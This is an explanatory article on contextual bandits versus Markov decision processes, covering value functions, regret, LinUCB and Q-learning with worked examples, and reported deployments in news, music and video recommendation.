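# Contextual bandits and Markov decision processes: when planning ahead and seeing more feedback change what an agent can achieve

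## What each model assumes and what the agent observes

Contextual bandits and Markov decision processes (MDPs) are mathematical models of an agent that makes repeated decisions and learns from the results. In both, the agent observes a situation, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a number measuring how well that went. In a contextual bandit, the action affects the reward but not the next situation. In an MDP, it affects both, so an action with a small immediate reward can still be worth taking if it leads to better situations. Both models belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies such agents, though some authors use that name only for problems where the situation evolves.

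*Machine Learning: The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) uses a standard medical example. A doctor who treats a series of different patients, making one decision for each, faces something close to a contextual bandit, because one patient's treatment does not change the next patient's condition. If the doctor instead treats the same patient repeatedly, the problem is an MDP, because each treatment changes the patient's state before the next one.

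Bandit research goes back to Thompson's *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another* (1933). The name comes from an imagined slot machine (a "one-armed bandit") with several arms to choose from. The MDP goes back to Bellman's *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957), a RAND Corporation paper whose worked example was deciding when to inspect, repair or keep running a factory machine.

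### The contextual bandit

The contextual bandit runs for T rounds, and each round has the same three steps:

1. The agent observes a context x, such as a patient's medical history.
2. The agent picks an action a from a fixed set, such as a list of treatments.
3. The agent receives a reward r for that action.

With bandit feedback, the agent sees the reward only for the action it takes, not the rewards the other actions would have given. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, every training example includes the right answer. An agent that stops trying an action gets no more data about it, so it can permanently neglect a good action that did poorly in its first few trials. The agent therefore has to try some actions that may turn out to be bad (exploration) while mostly taking the ones that look best so far (exploitation).

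Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, assume that the reward comes from a fixed probability distribution that depends only on the current context and action. Write r(x, a) for its average. The best policy, meaning the best rule for turning contexts into actions, is then

π⋆(x) = the action a that maximises r(x, a).

That formula includes nothing about the future. If the agent knew r(x, a) exactly, it would only need to choose the action with the largest value.

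*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) assumes that each context is drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A typical application in the thesis is a recommender system, where the context is a user's history and preferences, the action is one item from a catalogue that may contain millions, and the reward is a click or viewing time. Foster and Rakhlin instead let the contexts arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. This is possible because the agent takes the sequence of contexts as given and only tries to do well on it.

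### The Markov decision process

An MDP of the episodic kind has these parts:

- a set of states S, which play the role of contexts;
- a set of actions A;
- transition probabilities Pₕ(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s at step h;
- rewards, with average rₕ(s, a);
- a horizon H, the number of decisions in one episode.

Foster and Rakhlin add a distribution over starting states, and each episode begins with a draw from it. At each step h, the agent observes the state sₕ, takes an action aₕ and receives a reward, and the environment draws the next state from Pₕ. The episode ends after H steps, and the agent then has a full record of states, actions and rewards, called a trajectory. The agent learns over T episodes. Before each one, it chooses a policy, which may prescribe different actions in the same state depending on how many steps remain.

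The Markov assumption is that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next, regardless of how the agent reached that state. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that a designer can always make this assumption true by defining the state as the entire history so far. However, there may then be far too many states to learn anything about them.

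Some authors drop the fixed horizon and let the process run forever, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Gazi and colleagues describe this as an episode that continues with probability γ after each step, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), or about 100 steps when γ is 0.99. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts.

### Value functions and the Bellman equation

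Because rewards arrive throughout an episode, the agent needs a measure of how good a state is that includes future rewards. Value functions provide this measure. For a policy π, Vₕ(s) is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode if the agent is in state s at step h and follows π. Qₕ(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a, whether or not π specifies it, and follows π afterwards.

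For the best policy, marked with a star, the two functions obey the Bellman equation:

Qₕ⋆(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₊₁⋆(s′), summing over next states s′

Vₕ⋆(s) = the largest Qₕ⋆(s, a) over all actions a

with V⋆ equal to zero once the episode is over. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the average value of wherever it leads, and a state is worth as much as the best action available in it. Bellman's 1957 paper has a recurrence of the same form, with N counting the steps still to go.

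A simplified version of the factory machine example shows how the calculation works. The machine is either sound or worn, the operator can run or repair it, and the episode lasts two days.

| State | Action | Reward that day | State next day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | Run | 0.5 | Sound (80%) or worn (20%) |
| Sound | Repair | 0 | Sound |
| Worn | Run | 0.2 | Worn |
| Worn | Repair | 0 | Sound |

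We can find the best policy by working backward from day two. Nothing follows day two, so running is best in either state, and V₂⋆ is 0.5 for a sound machine and 0.2 for a worn one. On day one, running a worn machine is worth 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and repairing it is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the operator should repair it. Running a sound machine is worth 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.94 and repairing it is worth 0.5, so the operator should run it. The best policy therefore repairs a worn machine on day one but runs it on day two, which is why policies need to be able to depend on the step.

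Working backwards like this is called dynamic programming, a theory that Bellman (1954) developed in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* for decisions made in several stages. It works because of what Bellman named the principle of optimality: whatever the first action was, the remaining actions of a best policy must be best from the state that the first action led to. With ten states, two actions and five steps, there are 2⁵⁰ policies (about a million billion) that assign one action to each state at each step. Dynamic programming finds the best of them with roughly a thousand multiplications.

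The operator knew every number in the machine table in advance but still had to work out the best policy. Seldin treats this as the main difference between the two fields. A bandit is difficult only because of uncertainty, whereas an MDP requires planning even when nothing is uncertain.

### How each model contains the other

A contextual bandit is a special MDP in two different ways.

One way to write a contextual bandit as a Markov decision process is to set the horizon to 1. Each episode then has one decision, the starting state is the context, and the Bellman equation reduces to Q(s, a) = r(s, a). Foster and Rakhlin and Gazi and colleagues both present the contextual bandit this way. This formulation requires the contexts to be independent draws from one distribution, since every episode starts afresh.

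The other way is to keep a long horizon but make the transitions independent of the action, so that Pₕ(s′ | s, a) is the same for every a. Today's state may still help predict tomorrow's, as with the weather. The term for future value in the Bellman equation is the same for all actions, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Gazi and colleagues draw this as a causal diagram with no arrow from the action to the next state.

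An episodic MDP can also be treated as a bandit, with each complete policy as an arm and the episode's total reward as its payoff. This bandit can have a very large number of arms, such as 2⁵⁰ in the example with ten states. Foster and Rakhlin note that, unlike this bandit, an MDP gives the agent information during the episode, which lets it work out which of its actions helped.

### Regret, sample complexity and the scale of rewards

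There are two usual ways to score a learning agent. Regret is the reward that the agent loses, while learning, compared with following the best policy from the start. In a contextual bandit it is the sum over rounds of

r(xₜ, π⋆(xₜ)) − r(xₜ, aₜ),

and in an MDP it is the sum over episodes of

J(π⋆) − J(πₜ),

where J(π) is the expected total reward of one episode under policy π. With a horizon of 1 and independently drawn contexts the two definitions agree. An agent that never improves has regret that grows in proportion to T. An agent whose regret grows like √T is learning, since its average loss per episode falls towards zero.

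With longer horizons, bandit regret and MDP regret can differ greatly. Foster and Rakhlin's bandit guarantees hold for any sequence of contexts, including one that depends on the agent's actions, but they don't ensure low regret in an MDP. Bandit regret compares the agent with the best action in each context it actually met, and leaves out the contexts it could have reached by acting differently. Suppose every episode in the machine example starts with a worn machine and the operator always runs it. The operator takes the action with the higher immediate reward each day, so the bandit regret is zero. The MDP regret is 0.1 per episode, or 100 after a thousand episodes.

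Sample complexity is the number of episodes that an agent needs before it can output a policy whose expected total reward is, with high probability, within ε of the best. It does not count rewards lost during learning, so it suits an agent learning in a simulator, where failures do little harm. Regret, which counts those losses, is better suited to a clinical trial, where failures can harm patients. An agent with low regret also yields a good policy. If regret after T episodes is at most C√T, then a policy picked at random from the T that the agent used has an expected loss of at most C/√T, which is at most ε once T reaches C²/ε². Low sample complexity does not guarantee low regret, because an agent can explore with bad policies and still finish with a good one.

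A practitioner cannot measure either score directly on a running system. Gazi and colleagues observe that calculating true regret requires the value of the best policy, which nobody knows in a real deployment. They also observe that many theoretical bounds describe the worst environment in a class, and so may be far too pessimistic for a particular one.

Any comparison of the two models also needs a common scale for rewards. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1. The total reward is then at most 1 in a bandit round and at most 100 in a 100-step MDP episode. A tolerance of 0.1 is therefore 10% of the maximum in the bandit but only 0.1% in the MDP. Since the number of samples typically grows like 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance as a fraction of the maximum, a tolerance 100 times finer requires about 10,000 times as many episodes. The MDP would look much harder to learn, but that entire factor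 would come from the units.

Foster and Rakhlin avoid this by requiring the total reward of an episode to lie between 0 and 1. Any remaining difference between the models must then come from the difficulty of the task. Their condition is looser than capping each reward at 1/H, because it allows the whole reward to arrive in one step, as in a game that gives a reward of 1 for a win at the end. They also count data in episodes, so for the same T, an MDP agent makes H times as many decisions as a bandit agent.

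### Three meanings of "richer feedback"

People often say that an MDP agent gets richer feedback than a bandit agent, but "richer feedback" can refer to three separate things with different consequences.

**Rewards of actions not taken.** An investor who buys one stock can look up the next day how all the others did. This is full information, and Seldin treats it as separate from the choice between bandits and MDPs, since either kind of problem can have full information or bandit feedback. Learning the rewards of untaken actions does not change the best policy, and an agent can ignore them, so the extra information can only speed learning. In a contextual bandit, it removes the need to explore. In an MDP, the agent would still need to explore, because knowing the reward of an untaken action does not tell it which state that action would have led to.

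**Rewards and states seen along the way.** Two agents can act in the same MDP while one sees only the total reward at the end of each episode and the other sees the full trajectory. Each policy earns the same reward for both agents, so the best policy is the same. Seeing the trajectory can only speed up learning, by an amount that depends on the problem.

This holds as long as both agents' policies can act on the state. An agent that cannot see the state when it decides loses policies as well as information. Suppose the machine is equally likely to start out sound or worn. An operator who can see its condition earns 0.72 on average over the two days, while one who cannot does best by running it on both days and earns 0.67. Learning cannot close that gap, because an operator who cannot see the machine's condition cannot follow the policy "repair it if it is worn".

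When actions influence later states and the agent observes those states, the best policy has to account for that influence and may differ from the best policy without it. Suppose the operator instead gets a different machine every morning, sound or worn by chance. The rewards are still those in the table, and the operator still observes the state each morning. But the best action with a worn machine on day one is now to run it, because the operator won't have that machine the next day.

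The influence of actions on later states changes the best policy whether or not the agent observes those states. Observing them can help the agent learn about that influence, which the bandit model leaves out. If actions have no such influence, a record of the next states cannot improve on the policy that maximises immediate reward. Comparing a bandit agent in a bandit environment with an MDP agent in an MDP environment therefore cannot show how much feedback helps. Measuring that requires keeping the environment fixed and varying only what the agent observes.

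### One name for the environment and the algorithm

The terms "contextual bandit" and "MDP" are also confusing because each names both a kind of environment and a kind of algorithm, as Gazi and colleagues note in their survey of systems that interact with people. In a contextual bandit environment, actions do not affect later contexts. A contextual bandit algorithm estimates the immediate reward of each action and chooses on that basis. The algorithm can also be run in an environment where actions do affect later contexts.

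The survey by Gazi and colleagues covers both adaptive experiments and adaptive interventions. In an adaptive experiment, such as a trial that shifts new participants towards the treatment that has worked better so far, each person gets one decision, so a bandit is often a fair model of the environment. In an adaptive intervention, the system makes many decisions about the same person. HeartSteps, for example, is a phone application that suggests walks to inactive adults. Too many suggestions can burden people or lead them to stop using it, so Gazi and colleagues think that such an environment is unlikely to be a bandit.

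Designers sometimes set the discount factor low, or even to zero, in an environment they believe is an MDP, because when data are scarce, estimates of immediate reward vary less than estimates of long-term return. The resulting algorithm is close to a bandit algorithm. If it earns more reward than an algorithm that plans ahead, that is evidence that it works better with that amount of data, but not that the environment is a bandit.

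## The case for treating each decision on its own

When engineers at Microsoft began to improve a customer-support bot by reinforcement learning, they used a contextual bandit, even though the bot's many-turn conversations seem to suit an MDP. They trained only the step in which the bot either answers a question straight away or asks the user to clarify it. In *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*, Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019) explain that they eventually wanted one agent to run the whole conversation, but that this would take many more samples and much more engineering. So they gave the one step all the credit for the user's final verdict on whether the bot had helped, and treated everything the bot did between that step and the verdict as part of the environment.

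Treating each decision on its own removes the need to work out which of many actions deserve credit for a later outcome, a problem called credit assignment. People who try a bandit first tend to think solving this problem takes a lot of resources and is often not worth it.

### Complete examples and cheap exploration

A bandit decision is complete as soon as its reward arrives. Its record consists of the context, the action, the reward, and the probability with which the system chose that action. In *Contextual Bandits*, a tutorial for the open-source learning library Vowpal Wabbit, each decision is one line of text. The line `1:2:0.4 | a c` means that, in a context with features a and c, the system chose action 1 with probability 0.4 and received a cost of 2.

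*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that collects such records. Each record helps to score every policy that would have taken the same action in that context, including policies devised later. The data needed to compare K policies therefore grow only like log K. An A/B test, which gives each policy its own random share of the users, needs data roughly in proportion to K. The paper gives the example of comparing a billion policies with the data needed for 21 A/B tests.

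The simplest way to explore is ε-greedy. With a small probability ε, the system picks an action at random, and otherwise it follows a default policy. If rewards are never negative, the system earns on average at least (1 − ε) times what the default policy would earn, so the operator can limit the expected loss in advance by choosing ε. This guarantee holds because a poor choice affects only the reward for that decision. Operators can also forbid some actions. For example, Microsoft's support bot must hand over to a human whenever the user asks for one, and it explores only among the actions that such rules allow.

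Some systems may not need deliberate exploration. *RIE-Greedy* (Li, Kostyuk and colleagues, 2026) always takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but it refits the reward model repeatedly, and chance variation in the fitting makes the choices vary. In large business settings, this method explored reliably compared with ε-greedy and other standard methods.

*Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) warns that exploration can still lower performance during a cold start, the early period when the algorithm has little data.

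### How LinUCB works

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced LinUCB, an algorithm still in commercial use that combines a linear model with an upper confidence bound. It assumes that the expected reward of each action is a weighted sum of the features of the context, with separate weights for each action.

Write the context as a list x of d numbers. For every action a, LinUCB stores a d × d matrix Mₐ, which starts as the identity matrix, and a list bₐ of d numbers, which starts at zero. Each round has four steps:

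1. **Fit.** Calculate the weights θₐ = Mₐ⁻¹bₐ for each action. This is ridge regression, a form of least squares that keeps the weights near zero until there are enough data to move them.
2. **Add a bonus for uncertainty.** The score of action a is x·θₐ + α√(xᵀMₐ⁻¹x). The first term is the predicted reward. The second is large when the algorithm has rarely tried the action in contexts like x, and α sets how much that counts.
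3. **Pick** the action with the highest score.
4. **Update** the chosen action only, by adding xxᵀ to its matrix and r·x to its list, where r is the reward.

Suppose a news site has two kinds of reader, with x = (1, 0) for sports fans and x = (0, 1) for everyone else. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and α is 1. In this simple case the formulas for a sports fan reduce to an estimate of clicks/(1 + n) and a bonus of 1/√(1 + n), where n is the number of sports fans who have already seen the article. A sports fan arrives, and the site has two articles to choose from:

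| Article | Sports fans who saw it | Clicks | Estimate | Bonus | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match report | 24 | 10 | 10/25 = 0.40 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Transfer rumour | 3 | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.75 |

LinUCB shows the transfer rumour despite its lower estimate, because three tries are too few to rule it out. If the reader does not click, the estimate falls to 1/5 = 0.20 and the bonus to 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, for a score of 0.65. That still beats the match report's 0.60, so the next sports fan sees the rumour too. If that reader does not click either, the score drops to about 0.57 and the algorithm goes back to the match report. LinUCB explored the rumour without choosing at random, and stopped once even an optimistic estimate put it behind the match report.

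Real contexts have overlapping features, so one reader's click also changes the estimates for readers who share some features. However, when each action has its own weights, a click on one article does not change the estimates for other articles. In catalogues of millions of items, each item gets very few tries, so Aouali develops versions in which items share information, for example through common categories.

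### What the guarantees promise

Suppose there are S contexts, A actions and T rounds, and the agent keeps separate statistics for every pair of context and action. The best achievable regret then grows like √(SAT), leaving out constants and logarithms. This is because a bandit with A actions and no context has regret of about √(An) over n rounds. In the worst case, the S contexts come up equally often, so the agent faces S such bandits with T/S rounds each, and its total regret is about S × √(A·T/S) = √(SAT).

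With 100 contexts, 10 actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives a total regret of about 10,000 after 100,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round. After 10 million rounds it gives 100,000, or 0.01 per round. Cutting the average regret by a factor of ten therefore takes a hundred times as much data. The formula has no horizon term because every round is a complete episode.

A website cannot treat each possible reading history as a separate context, since the number of contexts S would be enormous. Linear models help because their regret can depend on the number of features d instead of S. For a fixed set of A articles, Li and colleagues state a regret bound of about √(dAT) for their linear approach. Foster and Rakhlin extend the idea to any class of reward functions that an agent can fit by regression.

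The guarantees are still improving. Erez, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multiclass and Sparse Contextual Bandits*, studied problems where only one action is right in each context, as when a system guesses a label and learns only whether the guess was correct. The standard bound on the number of samples grows like A/ε², where A is the number of actions and ε is the tolerated error. They reduced it to 1/ε² + A/ε, with the same logarithmic factor on both bounds, and proved that no algorithm can do substantially better. With 1,000 actions and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound drops from 10 million to 110,000 before the logarithmic factor.

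### The Yahoo news experiment

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on data from the most prominent panel of Yahoo's front page, which highlighted one article from a pool that editors refreshed every hour. The reward was a click. They condensed more than 1,000 facts about each user, such as age group, location and past activity on Yahoo, into six numbers. Five measured how close the user was to each of five groups of users with similar tastes, and the sixth was a constant.

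The researchers tested the algorithms by replaying a log of past visits. Yahoo had recorded the log in May 2009, when it showed randomly chosen articles to a random sample of visits. At each logged visit, the algorithm picked an article. If its pick matched the article the reader had seen, the algorithm learned whether the reader clicked. Otherwise, the researchers discarded the visit. Because Yahoo had chosen articles uniformly at random, this method gives an unbiased estimate of the click rate the algorithm would have had with live readers, provided that visits are independent. The researchers used 4.7 million visits from one day to tune each algorithm and about 36 million from a later week to evaluate it.

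They also split the traffic into a learning part, where the algorithms explored, and a deployment part, where every reader got the article with the highest current estimate. The table shows click rates in the deployment part as multiples of the rate for random articles, with all the learning data and with only 1% of it.

| Algorithm | All data | 1% of data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ε-greedy, ignoring the reader | 1.596 | 1.234 |
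| Confidence bounds, ignoring the reader | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| ε-greedy with LinUCB's linear model | 1.769 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB with some weights common to all articles | 1.730 | 1.482 |

The best-known result is LinUCB's 12.5% gain over the method in the first row. Most of that gain came from using information about the reader, since ε-greedy with the same linear model did nearly as well. The uncertainty bonus mattered more when data were scarce and during learning, where LinUCB scored 1.647 and ε-greedy with the same model scored 1.309. Sharing weights between articles hurt slightly with all the data but helped a lot with 1% of it.

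Since the replay treats visits as independent, it could not have detected an article that changed what a reader wanted the next day.

### Live deployments

Agarwal and colleagues tested a similar approach on live traffic. Over two weeks on the MSN homepage, the Decision Service raised clicks on one segment by more than 25% over the editors' order, even though it explored on 33% of decisions. On a second segment with ten times the traffic, it raised clicks by 5.3%. MSN made the system its default for logged-in users in early 2016.

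Fast learning was a large part of the appeal. When Agarwal and colleagues replayed a day of MSN data, the learned policy overtook the editors after 65,000 interactions, or about a minute of traffic at 1,000 requests per second. When they trained a policy on one day and then froze it, its click rate two days later was only 46% of a freshly trained policy's. A method that needs weeks of data could not keep up with a page that changes this fast.

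Spotify has used a contextual bandit on its Home page since March 2025. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri et al., 2025) describes how a neural network predicts which mix of music and podcasts will lead a user to play something, given the time of day, the device and past listening. The system explores on 1.5% of decisions, and exploring near the user's usual mix worked better than exploring uniformly. In an A/B test against a method that copies the user's mix over the past 90 days, the bandit raised the share of podcast recommendations that led to a stream by 36.6% and total listening time by 1.28%.

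The retailer Target uses LinUCB itself to choose and order seven of 18 recommendation carousels on its product pages, with a click counting as a reward of 1. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of almost two weeks in which the click-through rate rose 4.9% on the web and 2.4% in the app compared with a fixed order. Additions to the shopping cart per visitor rose 1.5% and 1.1%, respectively.

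These tests are good evidence that a bandit beats fixed rules and historical averages, but they provide no evidence that it beats planning, because none included an agent that plans. Rath and colleagues reject full reinforcement learning as "complex and data-hungry" without trying it.

### Why adaptive experiments fit the model exactly

In an adaptive experiment, researchers make one decision per person, so the bandit model fits exactly if the participants are independent draws from one population. Each assignment then changes only what the researchers know when the next person arrives. The model no longer fits if participants affect one another, as when vaccinating one person lowers a neighbour's risk of infection.

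*Adaptive Experimental Design for Policy Learning* (2024) describes a procedure in which researchers treat a fixed number of participants and then recommend a treatment for each kind of person. Statisticians call bandit feedback in this setting the Rubin causal model.

*Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving* (2022) used participants' survey answers to choose which charity to show each of them, avoiding charities that were unlikely to appeal to that kind of person. This improves results during the experiment, but it leaves little data on the neglected charities, which makes it harder to compare other ways of assigning charities afterwards. Giving every charity a minimum probability of being shown helps, but it leads to some worse assignments.

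### When the same user comes back

The main objection to using bandits more widely is that commercial systems serve the same people repeatedly. Monday's recommendations on Spotify, for example, may affect what a listener wants on Tuesday. The contexts are then not independent, and the agent has some influence over them.

Dependence between contexts does little harm on its own, since Foster and Rakhlin's guarantees hold for contexts in any order. The problem is that the agent's actions influence which contexts come later.

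Practitioners mostly accept that an action can influence later situations, but argue that the influence is small. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (2017) acknowledges that bandit algorithms ignore this influence, but notes their promising results in the many practical domains where it is limited. The designers of a tooth-brushing app, in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), expected each message to affect how receptive the user would be to later ones. They chose a bandit anyway, because the noisy data from 140 decisions per user were not enough to estimate that effect.

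Suppose one article gets a 5% click rate and another gets 4%, and showing the better one also raises the same reader's click rate the next day from 4% to 4.1%. By the usual standards for such tests (5% significance and 80% power), detecting the immediate difference takes about 7,000 visits per article, while detecting the next-day difference takes about 600,000. An agent that tries to learn both from a modest amount of data will mostly fit noise when it estimates the next-day effect.

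However, an effect that is hard to measure can still be large in total. If the 0.1-point change lasted 30 days instead of one, and the reader visited daily, it would add up to 3 points, three times the immediate gain. So the practitioners' reply is strongest when effects are both small and short-lived.

One way to check is to measure long-term outcomes in the A/B test. On MSN, sessions per user and average session length held steady or improved while clicks rose. That is reassuring, but a two-week test would miss slower changes.

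Another way is to keep the bandit and include long-term outcomes in its reward. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) notes that, with a carefully designed reward, a bandit can approximate full reinforcement learning. The fantasy-sports company Dream11 tried this on 6 million users in early 2025. According to *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026), its reward gave revenue a weight of 1, and short-term engagement and long-term retention weights of 0.5 each. In *Impatient Bandits* (2025), Spotify instead used early signs of how a listener responds to a podcast to predict the long-term outcome. It adopted the method for podcast recommendations after a two-month test on hundreds of millions of users.

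Both approaches can fail if the early signals are poorly chosen. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) reports a test of five push messages in which a reward observable the same day favoured the messages with the worst results on the outcome that mattered. With only five messages, this is a warning sign rather than a firm statistical result.

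## The case for planning over consequences

Spotify and Dream11 dealt with returning users by building long-term outcomes into a bandit's reward. This requires someone to decide beforehand which early signals matter and how much. Researchers who model the whole process as an MDP want the agent to learn this from experience, by observing which situations its actions lead to and what rewards it collects there.

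The best-known case for planning is Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018). They argue that an agent should choose actions by value, meaning expected long-term reward, instead of immediate reward, and place the contextual bandit only halfway to the full reinforcement learning problem. Supporters of planning think that most decisions worth automating affect the next situation. For example, a dull video can end a session in which the viewer would have watched five more.

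Advocates of planning object mainly that more data does not correct a bandit algorithm's error. If the operator of the factory machine uses one, it learns that running a worn machine earns 0.2 a day and repairing it earns 0, so more data only increases its confidence that running is better. It also records that sound machines earn 0.5, but it has no way to connect those earnings with the repair that made them possible. Never repairing eventually leaves the machine permanently worn and earning 0.2 a day, while repairing it whenever it wears out keeps it sound on five days out of six and earns an average of 0.42 a day.

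### Dynamic programming, from the last day backward

If the operator knows the rewards and the transition probabilities, the two-day calculation for the machine extends to any number of days. In the table below, each row scores an action by its reward plus the average value, from the row above, of the state it leads to:

| Days left | Value of a sound machine | Worn machine: run | Worn machine: repair | Best action if worn |
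| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 | Run |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Repair |
| 3 | 1.35 | 0.70 | 0.94 | Repair |
| 4 | 1.77 | 1.14 | 1.35 | Repair |
| 5 | 2.19 | 1.55 | 1.77 | Repair |

Each number in the repair column equals the value of a sound machine one row up, because a repair earns nothing today and leaves a sound machine with one fewer day left. With five days left, an operator who starts with a worn machine and always runs it collects 1.0 in total, compared with 1.77 under the best plan, and the gap widens with each additional day.

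When a process has no last day, the calculation has no obvious starting point. The usual solution is to discount future rewards by γ, start from any guess, and repeat the same calculation until the values stop changing. With γ = 0.9, they settle at 4.24 for a sound machine and 3.81 for a worn one. Repairing a worn machine is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.43. Below that, the bandit is right not to repair it. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a two-year simulation of digital therapy. Bandit algorithms did well when γ was low, but the best planning algorithm outperformed them as γ rose.

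### Q-learning, from experience alone

Real operators rarely know the transition probabilities. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways around this. A model-based learner estimates the probabilities and rewards from data, then runs dynamic programming as if the estimates were exact. A model-free learner estimates the values directly without building a model of the environment, which saves memory but can take more data.

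Q-learning is the classic model-free method. The agent stores an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it does the following:

1. Find the highest current estimate among the actions available in s′.
2. Multiply it by γ and add r. The result is the target.
3. Move the old estimate part of the way to the target. The fraction α is the learning rate.

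As a formula, the new Q(s, a) is

Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · (largest Q(s′, a′) over all a′) − Q(s, a)].

Suppose γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and the operator's current estimates are 1.2 for running a worn machine, 1.0 for repairing it, and 3.0 for running a sound one, which is the highest estimate in that state. The operator tries a repair, earns 0, and finds the machine sound the next morning. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7, so the error is 2.7 − 1.0 = 1.7. Adding half the error to the old estimate gives 1.85. After one trial, the estimate for repairing a worn machine is higher than the estimate for running it, even though the repair earned nothing. A bandit algorithm would have learned only about the immediate reward of 0 from the same trial.

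The 3.0 was a rough estimate, so early updates rely on guesses. Each visit to a sound machine improves that estimate, and later updates for repairs use the improved number. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and gradually lowers α, the estimates approach the values that dynamic programming gives. The agent can learn about distant consequences before the process ends because the estimate for the next state stands in for everything that follows.

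SARSA is similar to Q-learning, but it uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes in s′ instead of the highest estimate there. It therefore estimates how good the current policy is. The agent can then improve that policy by picking the action with the highest estimate, and repeat the cycle.

### Two early systems at YouTube

YouTube's homepage shows several videos at once, which makes planning harder because the action is a whole selection. With only 20 videos and three slots, there are 1,140 possible selections, and YouTube had around 100 million videos. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced SlateQ, which relies on the assumptions that a viewer picks at most one video from a selection and that only the chosen video affects what happens next. To value a selection, the agent multiplies each video's long-term value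 by the chance that the viewer picks it, then adds up the results, so it needs to learn only one value per video. In a simulation with 20 videos, SlateQ earned 6.3% more than random selections, while a learner that treated every selection as a separate action earned 2.2% more.

Ie and colleagues then tested SlateQ on the live homepage for three weeks with a small share of users. The control was YouTube's production system, which scored videos by predicted immediate engagement. The test version instead scored them by estimated total engagement over the current and later visits, giving less weight to visits further in the future. Both versions used the same network design and input features, so the change of objective is the most likely cause of any difference. Sessions in the test group consistently had more engagement time, and the increase was statistically significant. Ie and colleagues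 plotted the gain over time but did not give an overall figure.

The other early YouTube system used a policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly without needing to estimate values. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, raised the probability of each recommendation in proportion to the total reward over the next 4 to 10 hours. Their data came from older recommenders, so a video's probability could rise just because those systems had shown it often. To correct this, they weighted each record by the new policy's probability of choosing the video divided by the old systems' probability. If the new policy would show a video 10% of the time and the old systems showed it 2% of the time, each record of that video counts five times.

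An improved version of this correction, designed for showing many videos at once, raised total viewing time by 0.85% in a live test. The control and test systems used the same 4-to-10-hour reward, so the gain did not come from planning ahead. But the test is evidence that a system with a longer objective can run stably with millions of possible actions.

### Live tests from 2025 and 2026

In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared Q-learning with a greedy policy on 40 million users of a video platform. They trained a model on 700 million sessions to predict how a user would respond to a video, for example by saving it, hiding it or leaving. They then used that model as a simulator to train the Q-learning agent without annoying real users. The reward was the predicted chance that the user would save the video.

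In the live test, both policies ranked the same candidate videos, the greedy policy by that predicted chance and the Q-learning policy by its estimate of predicted saves over the rest of the session. The Q-learning policy raised saves by 3.69%, videos watched by 8.85%, and watches of at least ten seconds by 15.81%. Ben Ayed and colleagues did not state how long the test ran.

The increase in saves is the fairest measure because both policies aimed at saves. The gains in watching probably overstate the benefit of planning, since the greedy policy ignored watching. A production system that balances several predictions would be harder to beat. The agent also did not look very far ahead, since its γ of 0.75 gives an effective horizon of about four videos.

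A newer set of tests at Pinterest still accounted for users' later behavior, but without a reinforcement learning algorithm. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) used ordinary supervised learning to predict what a user would do after seeing an item. One prediction was a discounted sum of saves, downloads and screenshots over the rest of the session. The ranking score combined these predictions with the usual ones about immediate responses. Each home feed test received 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks, and tests elsewhere on the site had similar traffic. A successful session is a visit with at least one meaningful action, such as a save or a search.

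| Part of the site | What the new ranking added | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home feed | Reward for later downloads and screenshots | Successful sessions +0.36% |
| Home feed | Penalty for items that users open and quickly abandon | Successful sessions +0.16%, time spent +0.35% |
| Home feed | Reward for engaging with a new interest | Saves +0.42%, successful sessions +0.1% |
| Search | Reward for deeper sessions | Searches that lead to an action +0.25% |
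| Related items | Reward for deeper sessions | Successful sessions +0.15% |
| Notifications | Reward for deeper sessions | Successful sessions +0.14%, weekly users +0.11% |

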